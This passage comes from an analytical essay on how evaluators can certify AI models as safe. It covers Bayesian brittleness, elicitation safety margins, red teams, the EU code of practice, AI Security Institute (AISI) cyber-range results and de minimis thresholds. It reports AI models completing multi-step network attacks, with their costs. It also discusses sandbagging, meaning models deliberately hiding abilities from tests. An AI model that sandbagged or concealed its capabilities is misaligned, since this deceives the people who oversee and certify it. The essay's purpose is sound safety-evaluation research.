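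Work on language models has started to use sets of priors, but it still assumes that trials are independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, calculate a range of posterior distributions for how reliably a model performs the tasks users are expected to bring. They treat each task as a separate trial in a new session, and acknowledge that long conversations and agents with memory or tools need a different approach. Many tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the attacks on simulated networks, involve that kind of work.

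### Bayesian brittleness

Even a very small set of distributions can sometimes give extreme answers. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, prove this for a broad class of problems with continuous data. For any number of observations and any nonzero distance used to define the set, sufficiently precise data can make the range of posterior estimates at least as wide as the range possible under the original prior. They measure distance by total variation or by a related measure that also tolerates small shifts in the data.

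Their example uses an unknown distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1 and a single observation very close to one half. In the original model, the expected average is about one half both before and after the observation. They then alter the model so that observations in a tiny interval around one half are almost impossible, except under distributions concentrated near 1. The two models are nearly identical before any data arrive. After the observation, the altered model gives an expected average close to 1, because only the distributions concentrated near 1 could easily have produced that observation.

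A similar change could affect an evaluator who uses the full text of a model's output as evidence. Any particular long transcript has a tiny probability, perhaps one in 10^1,000, whether the model is safe or dangerous. Suppose we alter the description of safe models so that they can never produce the transcript the evaluator happens to see. This changes the distribution of safe models' outputs by only about one part in 10^1,000, but the evaluator must now conclude from the transcript that the model is dangerous.

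Owhadi and colleagues reject the objection that nobody would choose such a prior because it is tailored to the data. They reply that the worst prior in a sensitivity analysis always depends on the data, so the objection would rule out the whole method. They also tried to exclude unrealistic priors by requiring all the distributions to give the observed data a similar probability. In their example, the highest estimate before seeing the data is 50%. If every distribution must give the data exactly the same probability, the highest estimate stays at 50% and nothing can be learned. If the probabilities may differ from a reference value by up to a factor of two in either direction, it rises to 80%, and with a factor of ten, to 99%.

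Small errors in each observation can also build up. If the tolerance is 1% for each data point, a hundred points raise the highest estimate in the same example from 50% to 88%. An evaluator with a minimum detection rate of 0.01 has much the same problem. Each failure changes the odds by only 1%, so an error of that size in the assumed probability of failure can cancel the change.

*Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) suggests that, by these measures of distance, there may be no "close enough" model. However, Owhadi and colleagues find that Bayesian inference is robust when there are only finitely many possible outcomes. In their example, a bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn from the bag lands heads ten times in a row, there is a 91% probability that it is the unfair one. A slight miscount of the coins or a slight bias in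 the fair ones hardly changes this probability.

The numerical model is closer to the bag of coins. The evaluator records only success or failure, and a run of failures has a probability of at least 90% under the main prior. Moving 1% of the total probability therefore cannot change the posterior by much more than one percentage point. Owhadi and colleagues suggest that coarse models may be better for robust inference than highly detailed ones, which is a reason to base the formal stopping rule on simple results. Evaluators can still check the transcripts for bugs or deliberate underperformance.

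A strict target can nevertheless make the decision depend on a tiny part of the prior. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% probability of danger, assumes a minimum detection rate of 0.01, and runs 10,000 tests that detect nothing. The worst-case posterior is then below one in 10^44. If the evaluator instead assigns 0.1 percentage points of that 10% to undetectable danger, the posterior is 0.11%. Both probabilities are low enough to certify the AI model under the losses in the numerical model, but an institute that requires a probability below 0.1% would certify it in the first case and could never certify it in the second.

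## Anchoring the limit to a reference class

An evaluator who cannot defend a minimum detection rate for every technique that might ever exist may still be able to defend a narrower claim. The evaluator can ask what particular people could get from the model during a stated period, with the money and skill they have. Or the evaluator can ask how much further effort improved the performance of comparable models, and allow for a similar gain in this one. The group of people or past models used as a guide is called a *reference class*.

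### Plausible effort and a safety margin

METR's 2024 guidelines are an early version of this approach. They aim for a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, such as fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose), better prompts or better tools. METR gave several reasons for not testing the model exactly as the developer supplies it. Thieves, employees or users of published weights could fine-tune it, and many users would try different prompts. A developer might also have adjusted the model so that it fails the test tasks but keeps most of the underlying ability.

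After working through the practice tasks, evaluators run the real test and add a safety margin for what the developer or outsiders might achieve later, so they do not have to do all of this improvement themselves. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically and that the margin is large enough. METR recommended checking these declarations afterwards by asking another team to beat the score and comparing the model's later performance with the projection.

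To get a rough idea of how large the margin should be, METR tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks. GPT-4 completed 5% of them before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and the version released in June 2023 completed 30%. METR put the gain at 26 percentage points and compared it to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. METR then added better prompts and tools, and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

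METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to add much ability to a model that has already been competently fine-tuned, but it still expected substantial room for improvement. Its researchers had left many obvious techniques untried, and the tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, which developers may have done less to elicit. However, METR had dropped some groups of tasks on which an early agent never succeeded, which may have exaggerated the gains.

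These figures are now outdated. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, while AISI's more recent hacking runs were still improving at 100 million. Scaffolding can also matter far more than it did in 2024. Constantin (2026) reported in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that only Claude Mythos finished when the consultancy Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live network. A cheap harness, a kind of scaffold, then closed the gap.

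One possible reason is that a network attack succeeds only if every step does. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time completes the attack in about 3% of runs. If a scaffold raises its success rate per step to 98%, the model completes the attack in about 52% of runs. A margin based on short tasks could therefore be much too small for long ones.

### How the class changes the answer

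Suppose a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and the evaluator has set the danger threshold at 50%. METR's experiment provides two past gains that could serve as the margin. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides three more by comparing two successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones.

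| Source of the margin | Past gain in points | Projected success rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's work on the released GPT-4 | 8 | 38% | Certify |
| OpenAI's training of the raw GPT-4 | 26 | 56% | Refuse |
| Next OpenAI model, easy challenges | 49 | 79% | Refuse |
| Next OpenAI model, medium challenges | 15 | 45% | Certify |
| Next OpenAI model, hard challenges | 22 | 52% | Refuse |

The first figure might suit a developer that has already trained its model well and keeps the weights secure. The second might suit a developer that has published the weights after little training, since other people could continue the training. The gains between successive models matter if the certificate also has to cover whatever the developer builds before the next round of testing.

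The projection also depends on whether the evaluator measures the gain in percentage points or in odds. OpenAI's training raised GPT-4's success rate by 26 points, which multiplied the odds of success by about eight. For a model that starts at 30%, adding 26 points gives a projected success rate of 56%, while applying the same multiplication to the odds gives 78%.

With a longer record, the evaluator can attach a probability to the margin. Suppose they know how much further effort added to each of k comparable models within a year of release. If nothing distinguishes the new model from the others, its gain is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it turns out to be the largest is

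1 / (k + 1).

With 19 past models, this chance is 5%. If the largest past gain was 18 points, the evaluator projects a success rate of at most 48%, with no more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Under the numerical model's losses, certifying then has an expected loss of at most 50, compared with 100 for refusing. This calculation does not require a minimum detection rate or assumptions about the shape of the distribution of gains.

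Anchoring the limit to a reference class requires a large record if the standard is strict. To reduce the chance of error to 0.1%, an institute would need 999 comparable models, and nobody has such a record for advanced AI. The time limit is also essential, because the record covers only what people had added to each model by a certain date, and someone may yet get more out of even the oldest ones.

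### The reference-class problem

An insurer estimating how long a 60-year-old smoker will live can look at 60-year-olds, at smokers, or at 60-year-old smokers. If the customer also runs marathons, the insurer could look at marathon runners too. The customer belongs to all of these groups, which have different death rates. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the *reference-class problem*. A narrower class resembles the customer more closely but contains fewer people, and a class that matched in every detail would contain only the customer.

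AI evaluators have few past models to work with, so they quickly run into this trade-off. Suppose only four of the 19 past models had a training method like the new one's. If the evaluator relies on those four, the chance that the new model exceeds their largest gain is one in five, and the expected loss from certifying could be as high as 200. The evaluator would certify the new model using the broad class but refuse using the narrow one, even if the largest gain were the same in both.

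Applying the worst-case rule to the choice of reference class does not help, because an evaluator who excludes no class has to include models that were found years later to have unsuspected abilities. No margin based on ordinary models is then large enough. Choosing a reference class is therefore another way of limiting the ambiguity set. It is better than simply asserting a minimum detection rate because other people can examine the record and argue that a different class fits better.

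That advantage is greater if the evaluator chooses the class before seeing the model's score. Otherwise, a developer whose model scored 30% could search the table of past gains and argue for the eight-point margin. METR's proposed follow-up checks would also help by showing over time which classes had produced margins that were too small.

### A red team that stands in for the attackers

Redwood Research's analysis of elicitation uses people as the reference class. The developer tests the model with a *bounding adversary*, a red team (testers who act as attackers) at least as capable as the people who might misuse the model. If the red team cannot get the model to do something dangerous, those people should not be able to either. In Redwood's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors would outnumber the likely combined pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and its members would probably be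 more skilled.

The earlier calculation of harmful successes after release shows why this can work even without a minimum detection rate. Suppose that a dangerous model causes the loss of 1,000 only if someone succeeds in misusing it, and that each attempt at misuse has the same chance of success as one of the red team's attempts. Once the red team's attempts have all failed, the worst-case probability of harm depends only on the prior and on the number of attempts at misuse for each test. With a prior probability of danger of 20%, the results are:

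| Attempts at misuse for each test | Worst-case probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 15.0% |
| 100 | 19.1% |

Certifying has a lower expected loss than refusing when this probability is below 10%, so the red team can make fewer attempts than the attackers, up to a limit of about 2.8 attempts at misuse for each test. A maximin evaluator also has a reason to run the tests. If the red team and the attackers each make 100 attempts, testing and then certifying a model that passes has a worst-case expected loss of about 70, compared with 100 for refusing without testing and 200 for certifying without testing.

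The evaluator still has to estimate how many attempts the attackers would make and how skilled they are. Willison (2026) relays a similar point from Drew Breunig about defending software. AISI had found that models did better with more tokens, so Breunig argued that securing a system requires defenders to spend more tokens looking for flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. A red team can probably meet that condition if it represents a few lone individuals, but probably not if it represents the intelligence service of a large country.

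Redwood also limits the argument to a fixed model in a fixed setting. No red team can match the whole community of AI researchers, who may publish a much better technique next year. But the red team can read the same publications as the lone-wolf terrorists, so a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve. This reasoning does not cover attackers who discover a technique and keep it secret.

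A red team of this kind also cannot represent a model that conceals its abilities and might later use them unprompted. Redwood treats that danger separately, because comparing the skills of testers and terrorists provides no evidence about it. Developers would need other evidence, such as whether training the model directly on the dangerous task brings out better performance, or whether its scores depart from the trend across earlier models.

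### The EU code of practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires companies that sign it to make the same comparison with likely attackers. Their evaluations must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk scenario. They must also match the tools and scaffolding the companies expect the model to have in use. If similar models already have certain tools, and a company cannot rule out a similar use of its own model, its evaluation must account for those tools.

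The company writes the risk scenarios itself, so it largely decides which attackers it has to match, and that choice can determine the result. At AISI's prices in early 2026, $10 bought a hacking run of about 50 million tokens, enough for tasks that take a skilled person 14 hours. If the earlier relationship between tokens and task length continued to hold, $50 would buy enough for tasks of about 40 hours. With a danger threshold of 40 hours, the same model might be acceptable in a scenario where attackers spend $10 per run and unacceptable in one where they spend $50.

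The code also requires a safety margin but does not specify its size. In setting the margin, companies must account for possible improvements after the assessment, weaknesses in their elicitation, ways around their safeguards, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A record of past gains would help with the last of these. In each report to the EU's AI Office, the company must justify its margin and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. A company could write, for example, that its conclusion depends on attackers being unable to afford more than 200 million tokens.

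For some models, a company can avoid part of this work by comparing the model with a safe reference model. Samwald and colleagues allow a company to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if several conditions hold. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that harm. On all relevant quick benchmarks, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible errors and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must also know of no other difference between the models that could materially increase the risk, and it must allow a wide enough safety margin for what it does not know.

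A company that meets these conditions does not have to arrange an independent external evaluation of that risk. If the conditions hold for every risk it has identified, it is also exempt from sending the AI Office an updated report every six months. It need not publish summaries of its report either.

This makes sense if the two models have similar headroom as well as similar scores. But equal scores on a quick test do not guarantee similar headroom, since in AISI's experiments newer models often continued to improve at token budgets where older ones had levelled off. A benchmark can also be too hard to distinguish two models. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of the challenges in Irregular's most difficult category, but their results differed greatly in the other categories, so under the code GPT-6 Astra could hardly have counted as similar to its predecessor.

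There may be little evidence about the reference model. A model that was on the market before the code was published can serve as a reference without the full assessment if the company knows enough about it and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. A reference model released later must have completed the full assessment. This seems to prevent a company from comparing each new model with the last exempted one, which would let many minor increases in ability add up to a major one.

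If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. A worst-case evaluator would find that delay hard to accept, because the discovery removes the main reason for believing the second model is safe.

### AISI's cyber ranges from April to December 2026

AISI's tests on simulated networks show how quickly a reference class can go out of date. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small corporate network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 out of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Its performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100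 million tokens, and it could not complete a separate attack on an industrial control system.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the corporate network and 3 of 10 on the industrial one (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A certificate for the April version would therefore have been a poor guide to the version that AISI tested in May, although both had the same name.

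Both networks were weakly defended, and AISI had said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. It therefore built harder networks. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, wrote that the hardest, called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberate weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

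On each of the two earlier networks, the first model to complete the attack succeeded in 3 out of 10 attempts. An evaluator who used those results to predict how the first successful model would do on Zero Energy would have expected a success rate of about 30%, but the actual rate was 100%. Two cases make a very small reference class, but in 2026 there were no others from AISI's networks.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the models' cyber safeguards were off during the tests, so the results do not show what ordinary users could do. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that nobody was watching the network and responding to attacks, one of the usual Windows protections was off, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, AISI thought that better scaffolding, a larger budget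 or a person guiding the model could have improved the results. Real attackers might have all three, so even these tests did not amount to a bounding adversary.

A defender of reference classes could reply that this was a failure to predict new models, and that the evidence about the old one was still accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, and nothing in the results suggests that it had much more ability than its earlier tests had shown. That is a fair reply if each new model gets its own assessment. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber capability, below its top level of "Critical", but it did not rely on that rating for GPT-6 Astra. While Astra was still in preparation, OpenAI wrote that the model's preliminary test results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out" the Critical level.

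### When the cost of an attack falls

Even if a model stays the same, more people may be able to afford a dangerous use of it over time. If the price of tokens fell by four fifths, an attacker could spend $10 to complete the 40-hour tasks that previously cost $50. If the price halved every six months, this would take about 14 months. The attacker would need no new technique, and a tester who repeated the original evaluation with 50 million tokens would get the same result.

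Evaluators therefore need to express the attackers' budget in money as well as tokens, and to recalculate how many tokens it buys. They also need to look at the cost of a successful attack, which does not depend only on token prices. According to Zorz, the median successful run on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, a fall of about 60%. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, or about $2.30 per million, compared with AISI's figure of about 20 cents per million from early in the year. A new model can therefore make an attack cheaper than its predecessor did, even if its tokens are fairly expensive.

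Defenders change as well. After the December results, fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reported advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity authority, that an organisation's cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely out of date. A certificate that assumes a certain level of defence also needs review.

### Certificates that expire

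The natural response to all these changes is to certify a model for a limited period and then test it again. The evaluator then needs an upper limit only on what anyone could get from the model in the next few months, and adds any new technique that appears in that time to the next round of tests. The EU code moves in this direction by requiring companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A company can skip the regular update if the model has not changed, but a material advance in evaluation methods is itself a reason to update.

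Whether this prevents harm depends on how quickly a danger causes damage. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone will publish a technique that makes a certified model dangerous. The developer starts a new round of tests every six months, each round takes a month, and any round that starts after publication reveals the danger. The developer then withdraws the model, for a loss of 100. The delay between publication and withdrawal is equally likely to be any length from one to seven months.

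| Access that attackers need | Chance of withdrawal in time | Expected loss from certifying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month or less | 0 | 200 |
| 3 months | 1 in 3 | 140 |
| 6 months | 5 in 6 | 50 |

Refusing at the outset would mean a loss of 100, so temporary certification is worthwhile in the last case but not in the other two. If the developer instead started a round of tests every month and finished it in a week, it would always withdraw the model in time to stop attackers who need three months, and the expected loss would fall to 20, excluding the cost of the tests. But a network attack like those on Zero Energy takes hours or days, so even monthly tests would usually come too late to prevent the first attack. Temporary certificates seem better suited to projects that need the model's help for a long time, as building a biological weapon might.

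Withdrawing a model also doesn't stop an attacker who has already used it to write a working attack program or saved its instructions for making a weapon. And the longer a model has been on the market, the more its customers depend on it, so withdrawing it may cause a much greater loss than refusing to release it would have.

Publishing the weights rules out temporary certification. Under the EU code, companies should restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risks become unacceptable, but nobody can recall files that thousands of people have copied. In the example, certifying a model with published weights has an expected loss of 200 however often the developer tests it. The evaluator would again have to anticipate what the model could ever do with the best technique anyone develops while copies exist.

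For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the evaluator still has to defend a limit for each period, as METR did when it projected the time horizon of OpenAI's models six months ahead. A shorter period makes a sudden break in the trend less likely but not impossible, so an evaluator who refuses to rule out any possibility could not certify the model even for a week.

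## Dropping cases that are too implausible

Most defenders of precaution set aside far-fetched dangers first and apply the cautious rule to the rest. An AI evaluator could likewise remove the most implausible kinds of hidden ability from the ambiguity set, then choose by the worst case among those that remain. If the removed cases include all the dangers that tests could hardly ever detect, failed attempts lower the worst-case posterior again.

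This condition on precaution has several names. Sunstein built on Stephen Gardiner's conditions for using maximin, which limit the rule to "realistic" outcomes. Henry Shue calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement". Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, use the term *de minimis*, from the legal maxim that courts do not concern themselves with trifles. The US Food and Drug Administration brought the idea into risk regulation in the 1980s, arguing that many substances can cause cancer in principle, but that some are very unlikely to do so in the quantities people use. Carter and Peterson think it would be absurd to take precautions against a 1-in-19-billion lifetime risk of cancer from a food additive.

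### Low probability and lack of evidence

An evaluator can judge plausibility with a probability cut-off or an evidential standard. A probability cut-off excludes any possibility less likely than some figure, such as 0.1%. An evidential standard excludes any possibility that has no positive evidence or known mechanism behind it.

A probability cut-off and a requirement for specific evidence can disagree about which cases to drop. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might produce a working attack program by luck once in ten billion answers. The mechanism is well understood, but the probability for any one answer is far below the cut-off. There is no specific evidence for a technique that nobody has thought of yet, but nobody can show that its probability is low.

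Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, defends a standard based mainly on evidence. A threat is a *real possibility* if there are good grounds for taking it seriously, even if its probability is unclear. One example is the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which could eventually raise sea levels by about 3.3 metres. Scientists understand how melting could make the collapse irreversible but cannot say exactly when. By contrast, Hopster sees no credible scientific basis for the fear that 5G phone networks damage health, so the size of the feared harm does not justify precautions. Once a threat has passed this test, greater potential harm reduces the evidence needed for action.

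Hopster's grounds for taking a threat seriously include an understanding of how the system works, independent lines of evidence, expert agreement and historical precedents. Hacking ability that appears only with a large token budget easily qualifies, since AISI has measured it. Hopster also argues that someone with evidence for a threat can always give at least a rough range for its probability, and should act on the top of the realistic range. If the probability that an AI model is dangerous ranges from 0.001% to 10%, the evaluator acts on 10%. At that probability, certifying and refusing have the same expected loss in the numerical model.

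### Where to draw the line

Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, accepted that anyone who uses maximin has to exclude far-away scenarios, but found it difficult to draw the line in a principled way. Proposed probability cut-offs vary. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, and the philosopher Bradley Monton recently suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's figure.

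Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that no single threshold could suit every situation. Peterson had written that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson ask whether this would still be true if 10^20 people each faced such a risk of death, since the expected death toll would be 100 million.

Hopster replies that a boundary can be vague and contested while the cases on either side remain clear. This reply works if the decision does not depend on cases near the boundary. For example, with the numerical model's 10% threshold, an evaluator will usually make the same decision whether or not they count a 0.05% chance of undetectable danger.

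The choice of cut-off matters more to an institute with a strict standard. Suppose it certifies a model only if the worst-case posterior probability of danger is below 0.01%. The prior probability is 10%, including 0.05 percentage points for danger that no test would reveal, and the detection rate for the rest is at least 0.01 per attempt. With a cut-off of 0.1%, the institute ignores the undetectable part and certifies after 698 failed attempts. With Buffon's cut-off of 0.01%, it has to count that part, so the posterior never falls below about 0.06% and the institute cannot certify the model however long it tests.

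### Finding the probabilities

A probability cut-off also requires the evaluator to say how likely very low detection rates are, but the argument for considering every detection rate started from the evaluator's inability to do so. An evaluator who can show that undetectable danger has a probability below 0.1% can include that limit in the ambiguity set instead of dropping any cases.

Carter and Peterson add that a low estimate does not justify ignoring a risk if the estimate is unreliable. Suppose scientists put the chance that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion, but there is only a 1% probability that their estimate is correct. Multiplying the two figures gives one in 100 billion, so the risk appears to shrink as the scientists become less sure of their work. Carter and Peterson reject this result because unreliable estimates seem to warrant more caution. But if we instead set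 a separate threshold for each figure, a tiny drop in reliability can stop us from ignoring a risk, even if the estimated risk has become much smaller.

Hopster defends multiplication, provided the outcome is already the worst realistic one. Suppose a two-metre rise in the North Sea is the most we can realistically expect this century, after allowing for doubts about the climate models. Weaker evidence for a rise of that size then makes it less plausible. But an evaluator must already have allowed for such doubts to identify the worst realistic outcome, so they cannot use Hopster's rule to decide how large the allowance should be.

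The usual way to combine the figures is to include what happens if the estimate is wrong. If the probability of danger would then be 10%, the total is

0.01 × 0.000000001 + 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 9.9%.

Multiplying the two original figures leaves out the second term. Including it resolves the puzzle, because a less reliable estimate then gives a higher probability of danger. But the evaluator needs to know how likely danger is if the estimate is wrong. If they cannot set any upper limit on that, the worst-case total probability of danger is 99%.

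### A thousand unlikely routes

The result of a probability cut-off also depends on how the evaluator divides up the possibilities. Suppose there are 1,000 independent routes by which someone might bring out a dangerous ability, each with a 0.01% chance of working. An evaluator with a 0.1% cut-off ignores every one of them. Yet the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%.

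An evaluator who ignores all these routes estimates the expected loss from certifying as zero, but it is about 95, almost as much as the loss from refusing. With 1,100 routes, the chance rises to 10.4% and refusing becomes the better choice, but the evaluator still certifies.

In the essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a driver makes the same mistake by judging each mile separately. The driver finds that wearing a seat belt for one mile reduces the chance of death by less than one in a billion, and so travels 500 miles without one, despite having agreed that a seat belt is worth wearing for a journey of that length. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* concludes that ignoring a high overall risk to human survival by dividing the outcomes this finely "would be mad".

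The evaluator could instead apply the cut-off to the total chance that at least one route works. The 9.5% chance is well above 0.1%, so the evaluator would have to count it. But the total is hard to estimate because it depends on how the routes are related. If the 1,000 routes all work or all fail together, it is only 0.01%, and if no two can work in the same model, it is 10%. The list also leaves out any routes that nobody has thought of.

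Another version of the reply lets the evaluator ignore cases until their combined probability reaches the cut-off. In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) objects that this rule does not settle which cases to ignore. He imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. Each result is extremely unlikely, so the value of the game depends on whether the player starts by ignoring the small prizes or the large ones.

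Pruss trims both ends of the range of results, removing a total probability of ε. The player finds the level that results have at most an ε/2 chance of exceeding, and treats any better result as if it were at that level. The player does the same at the bottom. Suppose an AI evaluator sets ε at 0.2%. The loss of 1,000 from certifying a dangerous model then counts as zero if the total probability of danger is 0.1% or less, and in full otherwise, however many smaller routes the danger is divided into.

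But even with trimming, failed attempts do not affect the decision. If the prior is 10% and the detection rate has no minimum, the worst-case posterior stays at 10% however many attempts fail, so the evaluator can never drop the dangerous case. If the prior is 0.05%, the evaluator drops it before the first attempt.

Trimming also makes the decision depend on unrelated events. Suppose the model has a 0.05% chance of being dangerous, and there is a separate 1% chance of a pandemic that would cause a loss of 5,000. The loss from the model is no longer among the worst 0.1% of results, so the evaluator has to count it. Similarly, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* notes that trimming would probably not remove even a tiny chance of human extinction in the near future, as long as both better and worse outcomes are likely enough.

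### The total across many decisions

Risks also add up across models. If each of 2,000 models independently has a 0.05% chance of being dangerous, an evaluator who judges them one at a time and drops cases this unlikely ignores the danger in all of them, although there is a 63% chance that at least one is dangerous. Hansson warned in general terms that caution in each local decision may add up to a lack of caution overall.

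Lundgren and Stefánsson turn this into a dilemma. If regulators apply a cut-off to each small group of people, they may ignore a risk that is almost certain to kill someone in the population as a whole. If they apply it to the whole population over time, they have to predict the long-term effects of a new chemical together with those of every other chemical that people may introduce later. No real regulator can do that. The risk researchers Aven and Seif nevertheless think that the principle helps people to deal with real risks, as Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) report in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

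Pruss suggests trimming the results of a whole policy instead of those of each choice, so that small chances count if they come up often enough. An AI institute could apply this through an annual limit. If it expects to assess 50 models and will ignore at most a 0.1% chance that any of them is dangerous, it can allow 0.002% for each. The forecast need not be exact, because even with 100 models the total would be at most 0.2%. This largely answers the objection that a cut-off on the total is unusable. But the institute must still show that the danger it ignores in each model has a probability below 1 in 50,000, and tests cannot show this if they would never detect the danger.

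### Danger that would need a special explanation

Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, proposes instead that an evaluator may ignore a possibility if it would be highly *abnormal*, meaning that, given the evidence, it would need much more explanation than its absence. For example, a drive to the shops could start a nuclear war by injuring an important diplomat, but only through an extraordinary chain of events. Smith thinks we may ignore that possibility when choosing a shop, however terrible the result would be.

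Smith illustrates the role of evidence with radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials give off. If people know only that the average level is low, a high level in one batch would need little explanation. If someone has thoroughly tested that batch and found nothing, a high level would be much more puzzling, so it might be reasonable to ignore the possibility. Similarly, evaluators would not be justified in ignoring the danger in a new AI model just because most past models had no dangerous hidden abilities, but they might be if a thorough test of the new model found none. Unlike a cut-off on the prior probability, this standard gives evaluators a reason to test.

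It also prevents the evaluator from hiding a danger by dividing it into separate possibilities. In Smith's theory, a group of possibilities is as abnormal as its least abnormal member, so if the group is normal enough to count, at least one member is too. But this also means that abnormal possibilities never add up to a normal one. If each of the 1,000 routes would need a special explanation, the evaluator may ignore all of them, even though there is a 9.5% chance that at least one works.

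Lundgren and Stefánsson have another objection to any rule that ignores small risks completely. Suppose two paints for a playground are identical, except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a very rare condition. Anyone who ignores that risk must treat the paints as equally good, although one is plainly better. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* applies this objection to Smith's theory. Smith replies that people can use the ignored risks to break ties, and so choose the safer paint.

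That works only if the options are otherwise equal. Suppose a safeguard would add 0.01 to the loss and eliminate a 0.05% chance of losing 1,000. It would reduce the expected loss by 0.49, but an evaluator who ignores the danger would count only the added 0.01 and reject the safeguard. Smith's theory permits evaluators to either count or ignore abnormal dangers, so it would allow an institute to require the safeguard and a developer to reject it. The theory therefore could not resolve a disagreement between them.

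Any standard that requires evidence for a case faces a version of the division problem. Evaluators have plenty of evidence that people find better ways to use models after release, but none for any particular undiscovered prompt. Hidden ability can therefore seem fanciful or realistic, depending on how specifically the evaluator describes it. The broader description is more relevant because a certificate is meant to cover every technique attackers might use.

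If an evaluator requires positive evidence before considering a case, that evidence can also come too late. In the autumn of 2025, such an evaluator might have ignored the possibility that much larger token budgets would reveal new hacking abilities, shortly before they did so in newer models.

### Deliberate underperformance

*Sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, is the hardest possibility to exclude. It is a single hypothesis, so an evaluator who excludes it cannot be accused of dividing a large danger into small pieces. If the model hides its ability well, tests will almost never detect the sandbagging, and repeating them does not help.

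Suppose the total prior probability of danger is 20%, each attempt has a 10% chance of exposing a dangerous model that is not sandbagging, and a sandbagging model never reveals its ability. The table shows the probability of danger that remains after 1,000 or a million failed attempts.

| Prior probability of dangerous sandbagging | Posterior probability of danger | Decision under the numerical model's losses |
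|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | Certify |
| 1% | 1.2% | Certify |
| 5% | 5.9% | Certify |
| 10% | 11.1% | Refuse |

An evaluator who can defend a limit of 5% can therefore still certify, even though the tests provide no evidence against sandbagging. An institute that requires a posterior below 0.1% could not certify in any of these cases. To certify, it would have to reject sandbagging as implausible or find evidence against it other than failed attempts.

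Sandbagging is too plausible to rule out in general. *The Elicitation Game* used password-protected abilities to show that models can hide what they can do. Redwood Research points out that the strategy is easy to think of. A prisoner whose warden says "try to escape so I can see how clever you are" has an obvious reason not to try very hard. Researchers in 2026 also studied models that resist training-based elicitation. None of this shows that a particular model is sandbagging, so the evaluator needs evidence about that model.

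Redwood describes three kinds of evidence that could show sandbagging is unlikely. One is evidence that the model cannot work out how to sandbag. Redwood thought the models of the time were barely capable of the necessary reasoning and probably could not apply it reliably. Evaluators need to repeat that assessment for the much more capable models of late 2026, and a model that hides its other abilities might also hide its ability to do this reasoning.

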